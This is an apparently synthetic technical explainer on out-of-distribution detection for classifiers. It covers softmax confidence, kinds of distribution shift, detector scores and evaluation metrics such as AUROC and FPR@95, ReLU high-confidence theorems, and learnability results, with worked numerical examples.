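# Out-of-distribution detection in deployed classifiers, and which shifts cause confident errors

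## Confidence, kinds of shift and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a deployed classifier receives inputs from a different distribution than its training data. A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a mole, or "spam" or "not spam" for an e-mail. A network trained on photographs of cats, dogs and rabbits will label a photograph of a fox or a bus ticket as one of those three animals, because it has no other outputs. It also gives a number between 0 and 1 that users read as confidence, and this number can be as high for the fox as for a cat.

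Statisticians describe the source of a dataset as a probability distribution. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The distinction is less clear in practice. *ShiftGuard* (2026) notes that accuracy can change even when people draw a new test set by a nominally identical process.

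Anyone who deploys a classifier needs a rule for when to trust its answers. The simplest rule accepts an answer if its confidence exceeds a threshold and sends everything else to a person. A confident error is a wrong answer above that threshold, so nobody reviews it. Much of the research therefore concerns post-hoc detectors, which flag unfamiliar inputs using scores computed from a trained classifier without retraining it.

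### From logits to confidence

The final layer of a classifying network outputs one raw number per class. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of the $p_k$ is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and it is what most people mean by the confidence of a classifier.

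Suppose a photograph of a cat produces the logits 8 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "rabbit". The exponentials are about 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, their sum is about 2,991, and the MSP is 2,981 / 2,991, or about 0.997. If a photograph of a fox produces the same logits, its MSP is also 0.997, because the MSP depends only on the logits. This is plausible because the network learns to use whatever features separate cats from dogs and rabbits, and a fox may have many of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the more distant example of a cat-and-dog classifier, which can label an aeroplane with confidence if the picture contains features that tell cats from dogs.

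Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a modest lead in logits produces high confidence. A lead of 6 over the runner-up means odds of about 400 to 1, and each further unit multiplies the odds by 2.7. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) blamed this fast growth for much of classifiers' misplaced confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

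Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Its output depends only on the differences between them, so logits of 3, −3 and −4 give the same MSP, 0.997, as logits of 8, 2 and 1, although the evidence for every class is five units lower. MSP therefore cannot use any information that the overall level carries about an input.

MSP measures how far one class leads the others. Li and colleagues distinguish this doubt about the label from doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution, and either can occur without the other. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has many pictures that contain objects from several classes. The classifier spreads its probabilities out on such pictures, so MSP falls even though the pictures are ID. The fox with logits 8, 2 and 1 is the reverse case, because it is OOD but has a high MSP.

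MSP nevertheless became the field's baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed in 2016 that misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs tend to get lower scores than correctly classified ones, even when the scores are inflated. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still describes MSP as a strong baseline for detecting a classifier's mistakes.

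### Kinds of shift

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same. For example, a cat photographed at dusk through a dirty window looks different from the training pictures, but it still has a correct label, and the classifier may well give it. Li and colleagues count even drastic changes, such as from handwritten to typed characters or from photographs to cartoons, as covariate shift.

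The fox is a case of semantic shift. Its true class is missing from the training labels, so every answer the classifier can give is wrong.

Under these definitions, some changes that look semantic are not. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears and receives apes of a breed absent from its training data. The breed is new, but "ape" is still a correct label that the classifier can give, so the shift is not semantic, as with the dusk photograph. They count it as a sub-class shift, along with scans from a different hospital's machine and satellite images from another season.

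OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. For the pet classifier, the fox is near-OOD because it is a furry animal photographed much as pets are, while the bus ticket is far-OOD. For Jaeger and colleagues' ape-and-bear classifier, a meerkat is the near case and a house number is the far one. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near-OOD data more formally as having only a semantic shift, and far-OOD data as also having a marked covariate shift, which makes them easier to distinguish from ID data. Jaeger and colleagues object to the word "near" because it ignores covariate shifts that are even nearer to the training data. Their objection is fair, since most tests of OOD detectors leave those shifts out.

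Shifts in text are also harder to detect when the new text is close to the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in newspaper articles, then tested it on tweets and blog posts. MSP detected words from tweets fairly well but words from blogs barely better than chance, because blog prose is closer to newspaper prose. The network's average confidence on the blog words was 93%.

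Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the cat at dusk. *COOkeD* counts covariate-shifted inputs as ID because the classifier should be able to handle them, while other work tries to reject them all. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao argue that accepting all such inputs makes sense if the classifier gets them all right, and rejecting them all makes sense if it gets them all wrong. Real classifiers get some right and others wrong. An "OOD detection" score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of shift the test contained.

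### Three tasks that share a vocabulary

OOD detection decides whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Failure prediction ranks a classifier's right answers above its wrong ones, whatever caused the errors. Generalisation is the classifier's ability to keep giving right answers when the inputs change. Papers on all three open with similar statements about safe deployment, and readers can easily mistake success at one for success at another. The pet classifier shows how the three differ.

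| Input | Source | Classifier's answer | OOD detection | Failure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a cat | ID | "cat", right | accept | rank high |
| Cat half under a blanket, as in some training pictures | ID | "rabbit", wrong | accept | rank low |
| Cat at dusk | OOD, covariate shift | "cat", right | flag | rank high |
| Cartoon of a cat | OOD, covariate shift | "dog", wrong | flag | rank low |
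| Fox | OOD, semantic shift | "cat", wrong by necessity | flag | rank low |

In the blanket and dusk photograph rows, a perfect OOD detector and a perfect failure predictor give opposite verdicts, because an input can be ID but wrongly classified, or OOD but correctly classified. Generalisation has no column because it concerns the classifier's answers themselves. If a better classifier labels the cartoon "cat" instead of "dog", the correct verdict for the failure predictor changes too. The fox's row stays the same however good the classifier becomes.

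OOD detection is therefore a proxy if the goal is to catch errors. Jaeger and colleagues object that many researchers say they want to detect a classifier's failures but test only whether a score separates one dataset from another. Such a test rewards the detector for accepting any in-distribution image, including the cat under the blanket that the classifier mislabels. They prefer to evaluate the classifier and score together with a risk-coverage curve, which shows how the error rate among accepted answers changes with the threshold.

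There is evidence that the difference matters in practice. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that methods designed for OOD detection or calibration often made failure prediction worse. (A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9 are right. This is true only on average, so it does not guarantee that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.) *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found a milder result on medical images, where better OOD detection or calibration did not necessarily improve detection of errors on familiar inputs.

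Training a network for detection can also harm its generalisation. Li and colleagues trained two copies of a network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. One copy had ordinary training, and the other had outlier exposure, an added training objective that pushes the network towards equal probabilities for all classes on a collection of outlier images. The exposed copy was better at detecting most of the test sets made of new classes, but its accuracy on covariate-shifted images of the known classes was lower by more than 10%. Training that lowers confidence on unfamiliar images also lowers it on known classes in unfamiliar conditions, such as a cat at dusk.

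### AUROC and FPR@95 on ten scores

A detector outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold. The literature mostly uses two measures of detector performance, and an example with ten invented inputs illustrates both. The score in this example is MSP, so a higher score means a more familiar input.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ID inputs | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
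| Five OOD inputs | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is computed by plotting the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold falls. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. The five ID and five OOD inputs here form 25 pairs. The ID input at 0.99 scores higher than all five OOD inputs. Those at 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than four, all except the one at 0.98, and the ID input at 0.60 scores higher than two. The ID input therefore scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

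FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, fixes the threshold instead. We lower the threshold until the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then measure the share of OOD inputs it also accepts, so lower is better. (ID inputs are the "positives" here, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. With an alarm, a false positive would usually mean an ID input that it flags.) With only five ID inputs, the detector has to accept all of them, which puts the threshold at 0.60. It then also accepts the OOD inputs at 0.98, 0.80 and 0.70, so FPR@95 is 60%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported as its main result that its method, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before taking the MSP, cut FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

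FPR@95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID inputs. Raising the single score of 0.60 to 0.85 lowers it from 60% to 20%, while AUROC rises only from 0.76 to 0.84. Averly and Chao set the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID inputs. Misclassified inputs tend to have low scores, so leaving them out can raise the threshold and exclude more OOD inputs. Figures computed this way are not quite comparable with those computed on all ID inputs.

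The same ten scores can be used for failure prediction with different labels. Suppose the ID input at 0.60 is the cat under the blanket, which the classifier gets wrong, and the OOD input at 0.98 is the cat at dusk, which it gets right. The other OOD inputs are foxes, which it gets wrong. The right answers then have scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90, and the wrong ones 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so a mediocre OOD detector, with an AUROC of 0.76, is a perfect failure predictor, with an AUROC of 1.0.

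AUROC measures only how well scores rank inputs, so it can be high even when a classifier is far too confident on OOD inputs. The digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on noise but still reached an AUROC of 0.90 for telling noise from digits, because real digits mostly scored even higher. A threshold of 0.9 chosen by intuition would have let much of the noise through. Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group is far more common than the other, as when OOD inputs are rare.

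### The standard scores

MSP is one way to reduce a network's output to a single number. Other common methods differ in whether they use the logits or the features, and in what they assume about them. The features are the vector in the last layer before the logits, often several hundred numbers long.

**Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits:

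$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k / T}$$

$T$ is a constant, normally 1. Familiar inputs should have low energy, and researchers usually report the negative energy $-E(x)$ so that higher again means more familiar. With $T = 1$, the logits 8, 2 and 1 give a negative energy of about 8.0, and the logits 3, −3 and −4 give about 3.0, although MSP is 0.997 for both. The logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

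The case for energy is that training lowers it on the training data, so it should track how common an input is. This argument is loose because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on differences between logits, as softmax does. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the loss, so the loss alone doesn't fix the level of the energy. That level is often informative, but this is an empirical finding. Some classes also generally receive larger logits than others. *TriScore* (2026) tries to correct for this by subtracting each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy.

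**Mahalanobis distance.** Here the idea is to look at where an input lands among the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the training features $f(x)$ for each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how the features vary around those means. The score is the negative squared distance to the closest class:

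$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each direction by how much familiar inputs vary along it. Suppose one feature has variance 4 and another has variance 0.25. An input two units from the class mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 4 / 4 = 1. An input two units away along the second has a squared distance of 4 / 0.25 = 16, because familiar inputs rarely vary that much along it.

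The formula models each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, with the same shape for every class. The method that Lee and colleagues recommend adds two steps, a small deliberate change to the input and a weighted sum of scores from several layers. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD inputs, FPR@95 was about 68% for MSP, 45% for the bare formula and 4% for the full method. In a table of results, "Mahalanobis" can mean either the bare formula or the full method.

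**Nearest neighbours.** Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the features of each class and found that they did not follow a Gaussian distribution. Their score does without the assumption. It first scales every feature vector to length 1, which gives $z = f(x) / \lVert f(x) \rVert$, and then measures the distance from the new input to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training inputs:

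$$S(x) = -\,\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The distance from an input to its $k$-th nearest neighbour is smaller in crowded regions than in empty ones. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ with CIFAR-10 as training data. The method has to store the features of the whole training set, but search software finds the neighbours in milliseconds. The threshold is set using only ID data.

**Kernel density.** This score estimates directly how densely the training data lie around an input. It places a small bump on every training value and averages the heights of all the bumps at the new value. For a single feature $f$ and $M$ training inputs:

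$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-(f(x) - f(x_i))^2 / \sigma^2}$$

If three training inputs have the values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 and the width $\sigma$ is 1, a new input at 1.1 scores 0.98 and one at 4 scores 0.0002. The scores depend heavily on the width, because wide bumps merge into one smooth curve, while narrow ones have such sharp peaks that even a new ID input falls between them and scores low.

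Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, trace the first use of kernel density estimation for OOD detection to 1994, on inputs with only 12 dimensions. Density estimates become less accurate as the number of dimensions grows, and modern features have hundreds. Erdil and colleagues therefore estimate a separate one-dimensional density for each channel of each layer and combine the results with learned weights. Learning the weights requires examples of OOD inputs, for which they use training images altered slightly to mislead the network.

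Sun and colleagues compared four of these scores on one network trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. The OOD inputs came from five other image collections, including house numbers and photographs of places. All figures are percentages.

| Score | FPR@95, house numbers | FPR@95, places | FPR@95, average of five | AUROC, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.7 | 62.5 | 57.7 | 90.9 |
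| Energy | 54.4 | 42.8 | 38.0 | 93.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 9.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 | 86.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 28.0 | 47.8 | 29.2 | 94.6 |

The nearest-neighbour method has the best averages, but the people who proposed it ran the test. Mahalanobis ties with energy on average FPR@95 and has the worst average AUROC of the four, behind plain MSP. It let through 9% of the house numbers and 84% of the places, so testing it on house numbers alone would have greatly overstated how well it works.

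## What has been proved about confidence and detection

A proof about a detector can cover every possible input, while tests on five image collections cannot show how well it would work on a sixth. But the proof holds only under its assumptions, which a real classifier may not meet.

### Confidence far from the training data

Many classifiers are ReLU networks. Their layers multiply the inputs by weights, add constants, and apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each unit therefore either outputs zero or passes its value on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between the two, the whole network reduces to one linear formula plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits are

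$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

where the matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ differ from region to region. Convolutions, skip connections and pooling all preserve this property.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this structure to prove that confidence approaches 1 along almost every direction. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $t$ moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually stays in one. From then on the logit of class $k$ is $t \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for that class. The lead of the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ grows in proportion to $t$, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

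The theorem assumes that no region's $V$ has two identical rows, because two classes with identical rows would never separate. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak assumption for a normally trained network. "Almost every" excludes only the directions in which two classes tie, and a randomly chosen direction has probability zero of being one of them.

Consider a network with one input $x$ and two classes, whose logits are $x$ and $-x$. Its confidence in the first class is $1/(1 + e^{-2x})$, which is 0.88 at $x = 1$, 0.98 at $x = 2$ and 0.99995 at $x = 5$. If all the training inputs lay between −2 and 2, nothing in the data justifies more certainty at 5 than at 2. The confidence rises because the network extends the straight line that fitted the training data.

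Rescaling the logits only moves the problem to more distant inputs. Dividing them by 10 lowers the confidence at $x = 5$ to 0.73, but it is back at 0.99995 by $x = 50$. Refusing to answer when confidence is below a threshold does not help either, because confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 1 as $x$ grows. Energy also fails in this example, because the negative energy rises from 1.1 at $x = 1$ to 5.0 at $x = 5$, so the distant input scores as more familiar than the near one.

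Other kinds of classifier behave differently. Hein and colleagues proved the opposite result for radial basis function networks, which build each logit from bumps centred on the training inputs:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} w_{kl} \, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Far from all the training inputs, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the confidence approaches $1/K$ for $K$ classes. The theorem gives the distance at which this happens. With two classes, $\gamma = 1$, and weights whose differences between the classes sum to 10, an input 2.5 units from its closest training input has a confidence between 0.49 and 0.51. Hein and colleagues left a similar proof for a class of neural networks as an open problem.

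**Images with bounded pixels.** The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded, usually between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled up without limit. To test how much protection this gives, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1, which takes most pixel values outside the permitted range. After they moved the values back into the range, the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the images.

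However, these images are unusual. They are nearly white, because about 88% of their values exceed 1 after multiplication by 8.1 and are then clipped to 1. On smoothed noise that needed no clipping, the same network had an average confidence of 0.83, compared with 0.95 on CIFAR-10. Limiting the range of pixel values therefore removes the guarantee of extreme confidence, but networks can still be very confident on meaningless images.

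**Training on noise.** Hein and colleagues also trained networks with a method similar to outlier exposure, using noise images as the outliers. In the stronger version, an algorithm searches near each noise image for the variant that gets the highest confidence, and the network trains on that variant. On CIFAR-10, this lowered average confidence on noise to 0.10, the minimum possible with ten classes, without reducing accuracy. FPR@95 fell from 78% to 12% when the OOD inputs were house numbers. It barely changed, from 71.5% to 71.1%, when they were photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes but was the OOD set most like the training data. The theorem still held for these networks, and scaling the input by a median factor of 45 was enough to restore 99.9% confidence.

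**An added class.** Another remedy is to give the network an extra output for "none of these". An ordinary extra output doesn't escape the theorem, because its logit is linear in each region like all the others. Some class still wins along each direction, and nothing ensures that it is the extra one. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, changed the formula for the extra logit. Where $g(x)$ is the feature vector, they set

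$$z_{K+1}(x) = w \cdot g(x)^2 + b$$

with each feature squared separately and every weight in $w$ positive. The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, while this one grows with their squares, so it must overtake them eventually.

In the two-class example, an extra logit of $0.5x^2 - 3$ has this form. At $x = 1$ the three logits are 1, −1 and −2.5, and the confidence in the first class is 0.86, close to the 0.88 without the extra logit. At $x = 5$ the logits are 5, −5 and 9.5, so the first class has a probability of 0.01 and the extra class 0.99. The extra class becomes the most probable at about $x = 3.6$.

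Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 assorted images and compared this approach with other methods. Their far-away inputs were random noise multiplied by 10,000. Results for the realistic test are averages over six datasets, two of which are also noise. All figures are FPR@95 in per cent for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Far-away noise | Six realistic sets |
|---|---|---|
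| Ordinary training | 100 | 51.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 100 | 11.7 |
| Ordinary "none" class | 20 | 5.7 |
| Squared "none" class | 0 | 6.0 |
| Gaussian clouds fitted to the features | 0 | 38.0 |

The 20% for the ordinary "none" class is an average over five runs with an error of 20 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. On realistic images, the ordinary "none" class did as well as the squared version. Fitting Gaussian distributions to the features also solved the problem with far-away inputs, but did much worse on realistic images. Protecting against far-away inputs is therefore largely separate from detecting realistic OOD images.

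Some networks already avoid the limit in the theorem. Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer separately for each input, keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation does not bound them, because it rescales by averages taken from the training data. Bounded logits are weak protection, though, because even a modest lead of one logit over the others gives high confidence.

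The theorem matters most for classifiers whose inputs have no natural limits, such as tables of measurements. A weight entered in grams instead of kilograms is 1,000 times too large, and a ReLU network may well become more confident because of it. A range check on each input would catch such an error with less effort than a new architecture. The theorem is less relevant to photographs. A photo of a fox is not far from the photos of cats in the sense used in the proof, so high confidence on it needs a different explanation.

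### Learning to detect without OOD examples

The results so far concern particular networks. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied whether any training procedure can learn to detect OOD inputs from ID data alone. They consider only semantic shift. The classifier $h$ has $K$ ordinary labels and one more for "OOD", and its risk is

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

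where $\alpha$ is the share of OOD inputs in use. If every mistake costs 1, $R^{\text{in}}$ is the share of ID inputs that get a wrong label, including those wrongly flagged as OOD, and $R^{\text{out}}$ is the share of OOD inputs that the classifier accepts. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of ID inputs and accepts 40% of OOD inputs has a risk of 0.16 when $\alpha$ is 0.2.

Detection is learnable if some procedure, given enough ID data, comes as close as desired to the lowest risk that any classifier in its family can reach. The same amount of data must suffice for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. Fang and colleagues proved that this requires

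$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

for every $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1, where $\inf$ stands for the lowest value that the family can approach. On the left a single classifier does both jobs. On the right one classifier specialises in ID inputs and another in OOD inputs. The condition therefore holds only if one classifier can match both specialists. It is necessary because ID data reveal nothing about $\alpha$. The learned classifier must be nearly the best possible when OOD inputs never occur, and also when almost every input is OOD.

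**Overlap.** Suppose that 10% of the pet classifier's ID photographs show only a furry lump under a blanket, and that half of the OOD photographs, all of foxes, show the same kind of lump. Nobody could tell the two groups of lumps apart. A classifier that accepts everything and labels the pets correctly makes no ID errors, and one that flags everything makes no OOD errors, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero. But a single classifier must either flag the lumps or accept them. If a fraction $\alpha$ of all inputs is OOD, flagging them gives a risk of $0.1(1-\alpha)$ and accepting them gives a risk of $0.5\alpha$. With half of all inputs OOD, flagging is better, at 0.05 against 0.25. With 10% OOD, accepting is better, at 0.05 against 0.09. Flagging is better whenever $\alpha$ is above one sixth, and the training data contain no information about whether it is.

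Fang and colleagues proved that detection is unlearnable if any of the possible OOD distributions overlaps with the ID data and the family of classifiers could do each of two jobs perfectly on its own, classifying ID data and flagging OOD data. With only one ID class, any overlap makes detection unlearnable for fully connected ReLU networks and for detectors that threshold those networks' MSP or energy. Fang and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that detection is learnable in some overlapping cases with several ID classes.

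AUROC does not depend on $\alpha$, but it has a similar problem. Suppose half of the ID inputs are of type A and half are of type B, and the OOD inputs are either all of type A or all of type B. A detector that ranks B as more familiar than A has an AUROC of 0.75 if the OOD inputs are all A and 0.25 if they are all B. The ID data are the same in both cases, so no procedure can choose the right ranking from them alone.

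A problem is "unlearnable" if no procedure is guaranteed to approach the best achievable result in every case under consideration. A detector for the furry lumps can still catch the other half of the foxes, and an unlearnable problem may have a detector that is good enough for its users.

Fang and colleagues also proved that OOD detection can be impossible to learn even when the in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap. This second result applies to families of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a family can divide into two groups in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough for a classifier to learn from labelled examples, but it makes OOD detection unlearnable if the family can flag any input as OOD and contains classifiers that accept unlimited numbers of different inputs.

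Several restrictions make detection learnable again:

- **Finitely many possible inputs.** For ReLU networks, and for detectors based on their MSP or energy, detection of separate OOD distributions is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite, provided that the network is large enough. Digital images meet this condition, but only in a formal sense. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has about $10^{7398}$ possible versions, and in the case of one ID class the family must contain nearly every way of dividing them into ID and OOD.
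- **Finitely many ID distributions.** This describes a developer who works with a few fixed datasets. Detection is learnable, for bounded inputs, exactly when one classifier can come close to the best result both on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them. The excess risk then falls almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ training inputs. Nobody can check the condition without knowing which OOD distributions are possible.
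- **Bounded densities.** ID and OOD inputs together must cover a space of finite size with a density between two fixed limits, so that OOD inputs cannot crowd into a tiny gap. The family must have limited capacity and contain a classifier that makes no errors, which excludes overlap.
- **A minimum distance.** If every OOD input lies more than a fixed distance from every possible ID input, detection is learnable with a suitable family. Nearest-neighbour detection then approaches the best result as the training data grow, if the space of inputs is bounded and closed and the ID classes are themselves learnable.

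The last case matches far-OOD detection, and Fang and colleagues consider it an open question whether near-OOD detection is feasible. Their theorems also give reason not to expect one detector to work everywhere.

### A weaker guarantee with more positive results

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, thought these results too pessimistic, given how well detectors do on many benchmarks. They still required low risk but relaxed the requirement on sample size. Uniform learnability, which Fang and colleagues used, requires one sample size that suffices for every distribution considered. Non-uniform learnability lets the sample size depend on the distribution, as long as the learner eventually stops and its answer is then probably close to the best.

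Their basic learner checks every pair of ID and OOD distributions that could have produced the training data, and accepts an input only if none of those pairs allows it to be OOD. If the true pair is among those checked, the learner never accepts an OOD input. Its only errors are then ID inputs that it flags as OOD, and fresh ID data are enough to measure how often this happens.

Suppose every OOD input is known to be more than 0.5 away from every ID input, and the training inputs are 1.0, 1.8 and 4.0. The learner can safely accept everything from 0.5 to 2.3 and from 3.5 to 4.5. It flags an input at 3, which may be ID, until it gets a training input within 0.5 of it. With more data, the accepted intervals cover nearly all of the ID distribution. No fixed sample size is enough for every ID distribution, because ID inputs may be spread over any number of distant places. If all ID inputs lie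 within a region of known size, a limited number of intervals can cover it, so a fixed sample size is enough.

Garov and Chaudhuri examined several other assumptions. In the table, "disjoint" means that ID and OOD inputs occupy separate regions, with no minimum distance between them.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | no | no |
| Known minimum distance | yes | if the ID region has a known maximum size |
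| Disjoint, with a smooth ID or OOD density | yes | if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| Disjoint, with a convex ID region | no, in two or more dimensions | no, in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint, with a convex ID region and a continuous ID distribution | yes | no, in two or more dimensions |

A small example shows why disjoint regions are not enough. Suppose the ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for one very narrow gap that contains all the OOD inputs. However many inputs the learner collects, the gap may be narrower than the spaces between them. If the learner accepts a share $s$ of the interval, it wrongly flags about $1-s$ of the ID inputs. A gap in a random place falls inside the accepted part with probability $s$, and the learner then accepts every OOD input. When half of the inputs are OOD, the expected risk is therefore about 0.5 for any $s$, although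 a classifier that flagged only the gap would make no errors.

Garov and Chaudhuri disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a family of classifiers suitable for ordinary supervised learning is also suitable for OOD detection whenever one of its members makes no errors. Their proof uses classifiers that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. This family has a VC dimension of only 1.

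Garov and Chaudhuri show that near-OOD detection is possible with no minimum distance between the ID and OOD distributions, provided there is a known limit on how abruptly one of the two densities can change. If the OOD density is smooth and is zero wherever ID inputs occur, only a few OOD inputs can lie very close to an ID input, so accepting everything in small intervals around the training inputs lets in few of them. If instead the ID density is smooth, it must be low near the edge of the ID region, and the learner can estimate it and accept inputs where it is high.

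In a convex region, the learner can accept every input inside the smallest convex shape that contains the training inputs. Convexity alone is not enough, because if nearly all ID inputs lie on the edge of a disc, the polygon through the training inputs misses almost every new one. A continuous ID distribution rules this case out because it puts no probability on the edge.

The two papers prove different guarantees, so they do not contradict each other. The newer results show that detection is possible in principle under plausible conditions, but not how much data it takes. Covering a range in steps of a tenth of its width takes 10 intervals in one dimension, 100 squares in two, and ten times as many cells for each further dimension. The learner also has to know the minimum distance or the limit on smoothness in advance, and nobody knows these for photographs of cats and foxes. Garov and Chaudhuri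 suggest that detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such favourable properties. This is plausible, but they ran no experiments to check it.

### Why low density is weak evidence

One of Garov and Chaudhuri's learners accepts inputs where the ID density is high, and the Mahalanobis and kernel density scores follow the same principle. It seems natural to treat an input that would be rare in the training distribution as a probable outsider. Li and colleagues argue that this is an answer to a different question. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on a ratio:

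$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

A density model trained on in-distribution (ID) data provides no information about how common an input is among out-of-distribution (OOD) data. If an input is rare in ID data but even rarer in OOD data, its rarity is not evidence that it is OOD.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The inputs −2 and 2 are equally rare in the ID data, so they get the same density score. But 2 is about 7 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID distribution, while −2 is about 400 times as likely under the ID distribution as under the OOD distribution. If 10% of inputs are OOD, an input at 2 has a 45% chance of being OOD, and an input at −2 has a 0.03% chance.

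To accept 95% of ID inputs, a detector that uses only the ID density accepts everything between −1.96 and 1.96, which admits about 48% of the OOD inputs. A detector that uses the ratio of the two densities accepts the same share of ID inputs by accepting everything below 1.64, and admits only about 36% of the OOD inputs. Using the ratio also raises AUROC from 0.86 to 0.92. No detector can do better on this example, because the two distributions overlap.

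The ratio requires the OOD distribution, however, and a wrong guess can lead to very poor detection. If the OOD mean is −2 instead of 2, the rule that accepts everything below 1.64 admits more than 99.9% of OOD inputs, while the density rule still admits 48%. Density is a reasonable hedge when nothing is known about where OOD inputs will come from, but it does not protect against OOD inputs that cluster where the ID density is highest. If the OOD inputs have mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the density rule accepts almost all of them, and its AUROC is 0.06. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data, assigned a higher density to OOD images than to ID images.

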